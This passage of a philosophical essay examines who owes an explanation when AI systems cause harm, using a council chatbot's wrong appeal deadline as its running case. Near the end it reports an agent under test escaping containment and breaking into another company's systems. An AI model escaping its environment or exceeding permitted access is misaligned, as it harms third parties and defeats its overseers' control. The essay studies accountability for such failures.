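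Hart and Honoré recognised that extraordinary coincidences, as well as free choices, can break a causal connection. An example is a tree falling on someone who is recovering from an earlier injury. A software failure might be freakish enough to count as such a coincidence, but an assistant repeating an old page that is still on the council's own site is far too ordinary.

The tenant can also ask about more than the council's link to the harm. If an employee of the contractor changes 28 to 60 out of spite, his choice may well break the causal connection between the council and the lost appeal. The council doesn't have to answer for his malice, but it still has to explain why he could change a legal deadline without anyone checking. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that a person can be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm. For example, a decorator who leaves a client's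 front door unlocked has something to answer for if a thief walks in, even though the thief chose freely.

### Porter on unforeseen harm

Even if the link is unbroken, we still need a reason why delegators should answer for things they neither controlled nor foresaw. Porter (2021) tries to supply one in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. In one of the thesis's examples, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into a road covered in tree shadows. The sensors detect the child late, the car prompts Jacinta to take over with too few seconds left, and it hits and injures the child.

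Porter compares delegating a task to drunk driving. A drunk driver may have no real control or awareness at the moment she hits someone, but people still hold her responsible because she chose earlier to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows responsibility back to a time when the person could still choose. Porter extends it to cases in which one agent acts through another. Delegating involves losing control of the details, so a person who decides to delegate can't later use that loss as an excuse.

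Unlike driving drunk, delegating usually isn't wrong, so Porter bases her principle on three features of delegation. The delegator instigates the task, the delegate takes the delegator's place, and the delegate does so with the delegator's authority. Instigating is not enough by itself, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter concludes that the results are as attributable to S, meaning anyone who took part in the decision to delegate, "as if S had acted personally". By "attributable" she means open to moral appraisal and to demands for justification, so her conclusion is more about answerability than character.

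An employer can't disown a clerk's wrong answer by pointing out that it wanted a correct one, because a clerk who gets a number wrong is still doing the job he was given, though badly. The same reasoning applies to a council, which might argue that it only authorised the assistant to give the right deadline.

The phrase about acting personally does go too far if it also determines what the account must contain. An official who had told the tenant 60 days himself could be asked why he said 60, but nobody at the council had a reason for that number. Elsewhere Porter states the duty more modestly, saying that the people who delegated should answer for their part in the decision, and through it for the harm. The claim that the duty persists after delegation requires only this modest version.

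Porter is much stricter about blame. She holds that delegators are blameworthy unless the delegation serves a purpose good enough to justify the risk, even if they take proper care and consider whether the risk is fair to those exposed to it. Jacinta is partly to blame for the child's injury if she was only enjoying the car as a new toy, but she may not be if she belongs to a carpool that uses it to cut pollution. Similarly, a council that wanted tenants to get help at any hour would meet this standard more easily than one that wanted to look modern. Someone can reject this standard and still accept Porter's view of who must answer, because she treats the two questions separately.

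Porter also considers what would follow if a system could choose. She thinks the systems of 2021 were not moral agents, but that later ones might be. Causing harm while pursuing a goal would not make a system a moral agent, since a mosquito does the same when it gives a sleeping person malaria, and nobody thinks it acts for moral reasons. Porter suggests that a system might one day learn to behave in ways that show real regard for others, and would then bear a small share of responsibility.

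Porter looks at human delegates to work out how responsibility would be shared. In one case, a landlord instructs a lawyer to evict a poor tenant, who will be left homeless. The philosopher Frances Kamm placed responsibility for the consequences entirely on the landlord. Jeff McMahan objected that acting for a client does not make the eviction permissible, and that the lawyer could resign. Porter concludes that the lawyer shares the responsibility, as does a delegate who deliberately goes beyond the instructions. In both cases the person who delegated stays responsible too, and Porter expects this to hold as long as a system acts as someone's proxy.

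Even if the council's assistant could really choose, the council would still owe the tenant an answer, though the assistant might owe one too. This is a good reason not to base the claim that a duty to answer survives delegation on the idea that software makes no choices. If engineers ever built a system that could choose, an organisation that relied on that idea would have to accept that it no longer owed an answer for that system's errors. It also couldn't explain why it answers today for its human staff, who do make choices.

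### Which parties each argument covers

The arguments cover different people and organisations along the tenant's route:

| Party | Strict answerability | Debtor argument | Delegation to software, on Porter's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who left the old page up | Yes, if removing it was his job | No, since he owed that work to the council | No, since he delegated nothing |
| Council | Yes, if its obligation outlasts the contract | Yes | Yes, through the people who chose and approved the assistant |
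| Contractor | Yes, if guarding against wrong answers was part of its job | Only if it undertook something towards tenants | Yes, through the engineers who prepared the system for this use |
| Supplier of the language model | Only if it had an obligation to guard against this kind of error | Not without an undertaking to tenants | Doubtful |
| Index, retrieval step and model | No | No | No, unless they could choose |

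The debtor argument is the most selective about who must answer to the tenant. Under this argument, the council must answer because it owed the tenant something before any software was involved. A contractor that made promises only to the council likewise owes its explanations to the council. The contractor also can't hand off this duty, so if it hires a hosting firm, it still has to answer to the council for the hosting.

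Software's inability to choose may explain why the contractor would still have to answer for its index, but it doesn't explain why the council would have to answer for the contractor. The council gave the task to a firm whose staff can make choices, and the firm then gave most of it to software. Porter's account better covers the first handover, which matters most to the council, because substitution and authority are present whether the delegate is a person or a program.

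Porter's account, however, excludes groups that cannot be reduced to their members, although she says her argument could extend to them if they turned out to be responsible agents. As it stands, it applies to the particular managers who decided to use the assistant, and the tenant would have to find out who they were. Under the debtor argument, the council itself owes the tenant an answer, which fits the way she would put her question.

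The model supplier is the least certain case. Porter excludes a scientist whose discovery ends up inside a system, because the scientist took no part in preparing the system for delegation. A company that sells a general-purpose model falls between that scientist and the contractor's engineers. If, as Kiener assumes, everyone involved in developing AI shares a general obligation, the company would owe the tenant an answer. That is hard to accept if the supplier had no idea its model would give out appeal deadlines, unless it should have warned its customers about this sort of use.

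## The objection that no one had enough control or knowledge

The most serious objection to the existence claim is that a person must have had enough control and knowledge to be responsible at all. Its defenders argue that each person involved in a machine's error either lacked control over it or could not have known about it, so nobody is responsible. This is called a responsibility gap. If owing an account is one way of being responsible, then nobody owes an account either, and some people harmed by machines have no one to ask for an explanation.

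### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias states that a person is responsible only if she has both knowledge and control. She must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely to act, and be able to choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. A driver lacks control if a stranger has cut her brakes, and a nurse lacks knowledge if she gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle, so people don't blame either of them.

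Ignorance doesn't excuse a person who should have known better, so the usual test is what she could reasonably have foreseen. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, points out that the foresight may have to be fairly specific. Anyone who runs autonomous cars knows that they sometimes hit people, but not which car will hit whom. Likewise, the council knew that assistants make mistakes, but not that this tenant would hear "60 days". Nearly everyone who uses AI would meet a test of general foresight, but hardly anyone would meet one that required such specific knowledge.

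Some philosophers drop the control and knowledge conditions and ask instead whether a harm reflects the quality of someone's will. Kiener thinks this may not help, because a crash can be bad luck that doesn't reflect poorly on anyone's character, judgment or regard for others.

### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias starts with cases where it is clear who is responsible. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users can't be expected to anticipate that. For complicated machines, the operating manual transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do.

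Sometimes neither of them has control. For example, a vehicle on Mars might fall into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this, and that society bears the loss.

He then imagines that the vehicle learns. After each stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these to choose later routes. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that he implemented the method correctly and that the method was sound, since similar pictures usually do mean similar ground. The vehicle based its choice on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not part of the original program.

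In another example, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible over the long run, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a given morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, the manufacturer can't eliminate its errors without stopping it from learning. Matthias thinks that societies will not give up such machines, and so will face more and more cases in which holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

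His argument directly threatens the existence claim because he counts answering as part of responsibility. He writes that holding someone responsible means either expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs or treating her as a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. He requires control for both, but he gives no separate argument for requiring it when someone only has to explain herself. The injustice he appeals to is much easier to see when the person faces censure.

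In a footnote, Matthias also allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it may be the main point for an executive who wants an explanation. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which at least assumes that there is an identifiable party to hold responsible.

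### Sparrow on weapons that choose

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that is harder to dismiss as an accident. An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or confused its orders. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the attack. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

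The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its original programming. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

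Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for weapons like long-range artillery. An officer who orders the guns to fire knows some shells may miss, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons raise a problem beyond unpredictability. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for the deaths.

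The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that nothing can be morally responsible unless others could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that moves other people. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose. Until machines have it, he thinks, autonomous weapons will resemble child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them.

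Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for each death in war, and that the relatives of the dead "are entitled to an answer" about who is responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody could properly be held responsible for what they do. This supports the existence claim, because if an army uses such a weapon anyway, someone has knowingly made a decision that was wrong by Sparrow's argument. The relatives can ask for that person's reasons even if the weapon selected the target.

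### The same elimination in the tenant's case

The supplier of the language model is easy to rule out, since it knew nothing about the council's deadlines. So is the model, which can't be punished and has no reasons of its own to give the tenant.

The officer is harder to rule out as responsible. He had forgotten the old page, but he could have taken it down, and if that was his job he should have remembered it. The contractor decided how the index treated old pages. The council could have tested the assistant on a few common questions about appeals before putting it online. The wrong number was in plain text on the council's own site, where anyone could read and correct it. Matthias himself contrasts such information, which people can inspect and correct at any time, with what a neural network has learned.

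The objection is stronger in a different version of the case. Suppose the council had removed every old page, and the contractor had tested the assistant on a thousand questions about appeals without finding an error, but the model still produced "60 days" without drawing it from any page. The officer would have nothing to account for, and the contractor and the council could truthfully say that they didn't foresee this reply and couldn't have stopped it.

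But it matters what they lacked control over. Let $C(x,e)$ mean that $x$ had control over $e$, and $K(x,e)$ that $x$ knew about $e$ or should have foreseen it. There is a gap for $e$ when

$$\neg\exists x\,\big(C(x,e) \wedge K(x,e)\big)$$

The elimination may well succeed if $e$ is the reply, but it fails if $e$ is the council's decision to let an assistant give out legal deadlines. The council made that decision deliberately, knew that assistants sometimes invent things, and had alternatives, such as referring every tenant to the official notice when they asked.

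A defender of the gap can reply that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for its outcome. Kiener partly supports this reply, noting that a justified decision to risk a bad outcome, made without negligence or recklessness, may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility. This seems right for blame. But the tenant lost her appeal through that decision, and she can ask the council why it took this risk with her deadline. Even if answering requires control and knowledge, the council had both when it decided to use the assistant.

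### What the critics of the gap concede

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) challenges the exclusion of commanders from responsibility, arguing that they do control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also relies on the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people who did not fire a shot.

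On this reply, responsibility still requires control, and the only dispute is over who has it. A critic could say that being able to withhold an order is too weak a form of control, since parents could also have prevented a grown son's crimes by never having him. But parents don't assign their son the task that goes wrong, whereas a commander assigns the weapon its mission, much as the council gave the assistant the job of telling tenants about appeals.

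Daniel Tigard denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). He thinks that existing practices of holding one another responsible can extend to AI, for instance by imposing sanctions on a system, correcting its acquired patterns of behaviour and checking that it improves. These measures could make the assistant more reliable, but they don't give the tenant anyone's reasons. Anyone using Tigard's reply to defend the existence claim would have to add that people must supply the reasons while engineers correct the machine.

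Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call control and knowledge a red herring. Research in cognitive science suggests that people have limited insight into their own behaviour and limited control over it, yet they still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant instead find a gap in vulnerability, because the tenant is exposed to what the assistant does without it being exposed to her in return. Someone at the council who has to face her may feel ashamed, lose her trust or change how he works because of what she says. Their view weakens the argument from missing control, but they accept that something is missing when a machine replies on its own.

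Peter Königs concedes more in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), allowing that gaps may arise, but only where nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent engineer is still blameworthy, however unpredictable the vehicle she designed, so engineers still have a reason to take care. Königs also complains that nobody has clearly explained how a machine's autonomy creates a gap or why a gap would be bad. On his view, the tenant in the harder version might have nobody to blame, and that might not matter much.

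In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne argues against Königs that it makes no sense to accept a responsibility gap and not be troubled by it, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be right as an argument about words, but it leaves open whether the absence of blame is a bad thing. Königs could stop calling the situation a gap and say only that nobody is to blame, and Champagne notes that Königs has anticipated this move.

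Champagne's more substantial claim is that real autonomy breaks the causal link between a machine's decision and the people who made the machine. Huzeyfe Demirtas had compared deploying AI to shooting an arrow, arguing that a soldier who took every reasonable precaution isn't responsible if the arrow kills the wrong person. Champagne compares it instead to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly. He doubts it would be fair to hold a police officer responsible for where such a bullet went.

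The revolver illustrates lost control, but whoever holds it still controls whether to fire. If an officer knows how these bullets behave and fires one in a crowded street, the person it hits will want to know why he fired. In the film, the detective throws the gun away. Champagne suggests either not releasing such robots or demanding moral answerability from the people who release them, though he insists that the demand must come beforehand.

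He also limits the gap to robots that are autonomous in a strict sense, close to having free will. On his account, a robot was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. The council's assistant repeats what is on the council's pages, so it is nowhere near this standard. The council therefore has no excuse even under one of the firmest recent defences of the gap.

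*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap, or that such a gap would necessarily be a problem. The chapter distinguishes a gap, where no one is responsible, from not knowing who is responsible. A person who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did is still responsible. Much of the tenant's trouble is this kind of ignorance, because she can't see how the council and its contractor divided the work. The chapter also holds that a gap would not remove the duties that come with a role. If developers can't predict what a system will decide, they have to think harder about possible harms, and those who neglect such a duty are open to disapproval.

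In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher takes the more unusual position that some gaps may be welcome. A choice is tragic when every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. Whoever chooses may suffer lasting guilt or face blame for an unavoidable loss. Letting a machine choose can spare people some of that guilt and blame.

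Even if Danaher is right about blame, the dead patient's family can still ask why the hospital let a machine decide and what rule it followed. The hospital can answer both questions and still spare the doctor guilt. His argument also doesn't apply to the tenant's case, because the council faced no tragic choice about whether to give her the right deadline.

### Whether the gap concerns only blame

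Even if nobody deserves blame for the invented number, someone at the council may still owe the tenant an answer, because owing an answer seems to require less control than deserving blame does. Blame is painful and can damage a person's standing, so it is unfair to blame someone who could not have avoided the harm. Giving an account is a lighter burden, and the person who hears it may agree that nobody did anything wrong. Kiener separates the two kinds of gap for a related reason. He thinks losing blame might do little harm in some areas of life, but losing the moral conversation in which people explain themselves to one another could be a serious concern.

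"We tested a thousand questions and none came out wrong" is also an excuse, and the tenant is entitled to hear it even if it is a good one. Someone who lacked control or knowledge can therefore say so in their account, but they still have a duty to give one.

Separating blame from answering doesn't determine who owes the account. The tenant's neighbour also had no control over the assistant, but nobody expects him to say so. The council differs because it owed tenants correct information and chose to provide it through the assistant. The separation therefore needs support from strict moral answerability or the debtor argument.

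Several philosophers would reject the separation. Matthias requires control for explaining oneself as well as for being blamed. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of the dead are entitled to learn who is responsible, so an officer who explained her reasons but denied responsibility would not give them everything they are due. Shoemaker and Smith connect answerability to judgment, so they would accept asking the council about its decision but might deny that anyone is answerable for an invented number that reflects nobody's judgment. This last disagreement is less important because most of what the tenant could learn from the council concerns its decision.

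A more practical worry is that AI may also make answers harder to give. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and held that Matthias had dealt with the first. They use "accountability" for something close to what this report calls answerability, and a gap in public accountability means roughly that citizens can't get an explanation of a public body's decision. If the council's managers don't understand the assistant they bought, they may be unable to explain much to the tenant. But people don't escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it, and the managers can still explain why they bought a system they didn't understand. Designers who aim for meaningful human control want people to be able to understand and direct a system, so that they can give better answers.

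### Closing a gap by choice

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's argument by elimination that nobody is responsible for what fully autonomous robots do, but note that it doesn't apply to the semi-autonomous robots then in use. They propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, volunteer in advance to take "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office. In return for the office's prestige, the holder would take the blame and punishment if the robots committed an atrocity, and the praise if they behaved well. If nobody was willing to accept this responsibility, the army shouldn't deploy the robots.

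The officer's agreement would then link her to the robot's act, so no causal connection would be needed. Champagne and Tonkens point to ships' captains, who accept blame for what their officers do as part of the job. They think consent makes this fair, unlike scapegoating. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contradicts them, holding that people are morally responsible for a result only if they played some part, broadly understood, in bringing it about. In practice the dispute may not matter much, since a general who sends robots into battle has certainly played a part.

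Kiener finds a deeper problem in the kind of responsibility Champagne and Tonkens want people to accept. Blame is fitting only when someone is at fault. If the general was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and signing can't make blame fitting if she wasn't, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by announcing that he is. Champagne and Tonkens can reply that armies punish people for breaking agreements as well as for moral faults, but a general who signs and then takes every care hasn't broken an agreement either. They changed their position in a 2023 paper, whose title describes a defense of "moral answerability" accepted in advance.

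In 2022, Kiener made his own proposal about answerability alone. He argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are, and, as Champagne notes, that they can do so after the fact. He compared this power to promising. A promise gives the other person control over an obligation, because she can insist on it or let it go. People who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, since it treats them as more than damaged objects. By taking responsibility, someone can give them control over the obligation to explain.

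Kiener limited the power to people involved in developing or using the system. If someone with no connection to the assistant declared that he would answer for it, the tenant might reasonably feel insulted, or suspect that he was shielding the council. The declaration matters most when it comes from someone whose part was important and close to the harm. Kiener admitted that people might not come forward, so the power might only narrow a gap. But he thought employers and governments could make accepting answerability a condition of certain posts. Unlike the blank cheque, this wouldn't require punishing someone who had done nothing wrong.

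When someone volunteers to answer for an error, the declaration can be useful even if it doesn't create the duty to answer. A woman may already owe her friend help with moving house because he helped her last year. If she also promises to come at nine on Saturday, the promise makes that duty definite. In the same way, a director who tells the tenant "I will answer for this" gives her a name and a date, even if the council owed her an account all along. If the declaration does create the duty, then nobody owed the tenant an answer until someone volunteered. Kiener assumed this in 2022, since he granted for the sake of argument that AI does create gaps.

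If everyone refused to take responsibility, the tenant would have a complaint only if someone owed it to her, not if volunteering would merely have been generous. Kiener thought that taking responsibility is sometimes obligatory, particularly when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. If that obligation is owed to the injured person, she had a claim before anyone accepted responsibility, and the gap was smaller than it looked.

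The council fails this test. It invited the tenant to rely on its assistant, so if it said it had decided not to take responsibility, she could fairly reply that it had no right to decide that. But the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that repeated a hobbyist's old page may have owed her nothing. If so, by choosing to explain how the error happened and take further questions, the maker would be giving her a claim she did not have before.

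## Long chains and many contributors

The wrong deadline passed through only a few people and programs. In a longer version of the case, the contractor's assistant sends housing questions to a specialist agent run by a second firm. That firm rents a search service from a third firm, and the service reads a copy of the council's site stored by a fourth. Everyone in the chain can truthfully say that most of the failure happened elsewhere.

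Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) summarises Thompson's argument that it is often very difficult to attribute moral responsibility when several people bring about an outcome together. Philip Pettit later described a "problem of no hands", in which a collective is responsible for something but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees think philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, mainly because of a fault in method.

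Finding out who did what in a long chain is obviously hard, but it is much less clear that each contributor owes less than they would have owed alone, or that all the contributors together may owe nothing.

### The pie fallacy

Contributors often talk as if responsibility came in a fixed amount, so that any responsibility the contractor bears reduces the council's. Alex Kaiserman (2021) calls this the pie fallacy. Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, rejects it by distinguishing full responsibility from sole responsibility. If two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, though neither is solely responsible. The presence of another assassin excuses neither of them, since otherwise a murderer could reduce his guilt by bringing an accomplice.

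Kaiserman's own principle, which Kiener adopts, is that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends entirely on facts about the person, the outcome and the relations between them. This principle is similar to the no-dilution claim but doesn't entail it. Responsibility can't fall merely because more people have joined in, but it can fall if the newcomers change how someone is related to the outcome, as they sometimes do. While only one copy of the old page exists, the tenant's loss depends on the officer who keeps it. Once two colleagues have copied it, her loss no longer depends on him, although he has done nothing different. Defenders of the no-dilution claim have to show that this change doesn't affect what he owes.

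### Putting a number on a causal share

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this kind of dependence. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular contributor. That contributor's degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Anyone who is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of his six voters could have changed the result by switching, so each has a degree of 1.

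Suppose three officers each keep a copy of the page with the 60-day limit. The retrieval step returns all three copies, and the model would have answered "60 days" from any one of them. Two copies would have to be removed before the error depended on the third, so $k$ is 2 and each officer's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Now suppose there is only one copy, but three reviewers check the reply and any of them could have stopped it. The error already depends on each reviewer, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the reply instead needs approval from only two of the three reviewers, and all three approve it, one would have to reject it before another's vote mattered. Then $k$ is 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

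| Arrangement | Degree for each person | Total | Could one person alone have prevented the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, each enough to cause the error | 1/3 | 1 | No |
| Three reviewers, each able to stop the reply | 1 | 3 | Yes, any of them |
| Three reviewers, two approvals needed, all approve | 1/2 | 1.5 | No |

The totals differ, so even this measure doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility. It also depends on how the error happened. If the retrieval step takes the first copy it finds and ignores the others, the case resembles one in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed, but it didn't, so his degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the person building the model allows for the possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.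 Kiener reaches a similar result for answerability. Someone whose contribution was only an unused backup can say that he didn't do it. The officers whose copies went unused would have nothing to explain to this tenant about her appeal, though their manager might still ask why they kept an old page.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person believed. It is her average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An officer who thinks it equally likely that his copy is the only one or that there are two more has a degree of blame of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot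 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The calculation can instead use what he should have believed, which is usually what a lawyer would argue about.

### Why a small share can leave a full duty

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, both of which matter morally, so 1/3 does not measure how full an account each officer owes. If it did, the no-dilution claim would be false, since the first officer's figure fell from 1 to 1/3 because two colleagues copied a page. They suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a low degree for every component means that the system can lose several and still work. With three copies of the wrong page, the low figures mean that the mistake can survive the removal of some copies. If the council copied the page a hundred more times, every officer's figure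 would fall almost to zero and the mistake would be harder to correct.

An account consists of someone's reasons, and the number of other copies does not affect them. The officer would give the same explanation for leaving the page up whether his was the only copy or one of a hundred. The exception is an officer who knew about the others and relied on a colleague to remove them all. His knowledge and reasons are different, and the no-dilution claim already allows for that.

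Sara Bernstein argues instead that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their actual causal contribution. Kiener reports that she accepts that the result depends on which theory of causation is correct. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributes more than one whose bullet killed only in combination with another. If it means making a difference, the first assassin contributes less, because the victim would have died without his shot. It would be strange if the tenant couldn't know how much she could ask until philosophers settled this.

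Kiener also argues that Bernstein confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. When two assassins fire one bullet each and both bullets are needed to kill someone, each assassin partly causes the whole death rather than causing half of it. The tenant likewise lost one appeal, so each officer's account has to be about the whole appeal rather than a third of it.

Some people can still be pressed harder than others for an answer. On Kiener's view, a person either is answerable or isn't, but greater responsibility can strengthen the obligation to answer and make it reasonable to approach that person first. A small role may also leave less to explain. A tester who spent one afternoon on the assistant can give a complete account of what she tested in one paragraph.

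Someone who played a tiny part in an error can still owe a paragraph of explanation if they had a duty to guard against it. Suppose a thousand residents had clicked "this page was helpful" on the old page, and the clicks pushed it up the rankings. None of them owes the tenant anything, because they had no duty to guard against wrong deadlines. An engineer who had that duty and contributed just as little would owe her an answer.

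### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

In two of the arrangements in the table, no single person could have prevented the error, so by Jiang and Naumov's definition nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility void, or responsibility gap.

Changing the order of decisions can create or remove a gap in responsibility. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses three factories whose choices can kill fish. Having all the factories decide at once is probably the worst arrangement for holding individual factories responsible. If they decide in turn, one sequence of choices makes the last factory alone responsible for the harm, while another leaves no factory responsible.

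For example, suppose the three reviewers vote in turn and two approvals are enough. If the first rejects the reply and the other two approve it, those two are both responsible, because either could have blocked it. If the first two approve it, nobody is responsible, because each of those two can say that the remaining reviewers might have approved it anyway, and the third voted after the matter was settled.

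Better rules can't simply remove the problem. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. For example, the officer might be responsible for the page being out of date and the contractor for the index ranking it above other pages, while no individual is responsible for the tenant receiving a wrong deadline. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) discusses a related possibility, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual is, and links it to Braham and van Hees's finding that such cases can arise when a procedure assigns responsibility only for the outcome as a whole and not for its separate aspects.

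These results would refute an existence claim that, under every procedure, some individual must be responsible for the whole outcome. They are compatible with the weaker claim that somebody must answer for something the tenant can properly ask about. Even in a void, each reviewer approved a reply containing a wrong deadline and can say why. But the weaker claim might not help her much. One person could explain the page well, and another the index, and she could still not know why anyone had combined them to give legal advice.

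Holding a group responsible helps the tenant only if the group can reply. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes three kinds of collective. Roughly, diffuse collectives are mere collections of people, teleological collectives have a common aim, and agential collectives can decide as a body. A council is an agential collective, but the officer, the contractor's engineers and the model supplier's staff do not form one together. Saying that "the chain" owes the tenant an account therefore gives her no one to write to.

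The council can fill in what the fragments leave out because it chose the arrangement. It is not in a void even by Jiang and Naumov's definition, since whatever the contractor or the reviewers did, it could have prevented an assistant on its website from giving her a wrong deadline by not putting one there. In a long chain, then, the persistence claim can identify a party whose account covers how the parts came to be put together, while the existence claim can't.

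### When too many people owe an answer

Kiener thinks that AI usually leaves many people responsible rather than none, which he calls responsibility abundance. He imagines a fatal crash in fog. Carol designed the car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it mistook a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, had fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for it even if neither did anything wrong, and that the same goes for the testers, compliance officers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed.

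He then argues that nobody has the means in practice to hold all these people to account, but that picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He writes that with a gap "we lack what we want", whereas with abundance "we cannot use what we have".

Both halves of the dilemma are easier to handle for answers than for punishment. If ten people deserve a fine and a court fines only one, he can complain of unequal treatment. But someone asked to explain his own conduct can't reasonably object that the tenant hasn't yet asked nine others. Kiener's remark that the tenant may approach those with more responsibility first is also hard to reconcile with the idea that any selection is arbitrary. She has an even better reason to ask the council first, because it owed her correct information before anyone built the assistant.

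The number of people who owe an answer also depends on Kiener's assumption that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation. If the obligation applies only to those who took on part of the task or should have foreseen this kind of use, many of these people would not owe an answer.

When everyone owes an answer, there is a risk that nobody gives one. The contractor may wait for the council to write to the tenant, while the council assumes that the contractor's support desk has done so. Or all of them may write, and she may receive six letters that each describe a small part and express regret for the rest. This is a reason to choose someone to reply first and collect the other accounts, but it isn't evidence that the duty has disappeared. If the council set up the chain without deciding who would reply, it must answer for that too.

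### Chains of agents

Many links in newer chains are programs that pass tasks to one another, which can make a chain much longer without adding anyone who has reasons to give. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, but people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. Someone who wanted an account would need to ask about those few decisions, however many actions followed.

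DeBardeleben mainly argues that consequences fall on the people and institutions around an AI system, never on the component that chose the action. An engineer may decide not to hide a failed safety check because she could lose her career. A model has no career to lose, and retraining it afterwards changes a product without giving the model a stake in what it does next.

In their proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry that each agent in a long chain may accept any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule and pass it on as an "unthinking router". A small misunderstanding near the start can then reach the end of the chain. They think it may be unreasonable to expect the person at the start to audit an agent many steps away.

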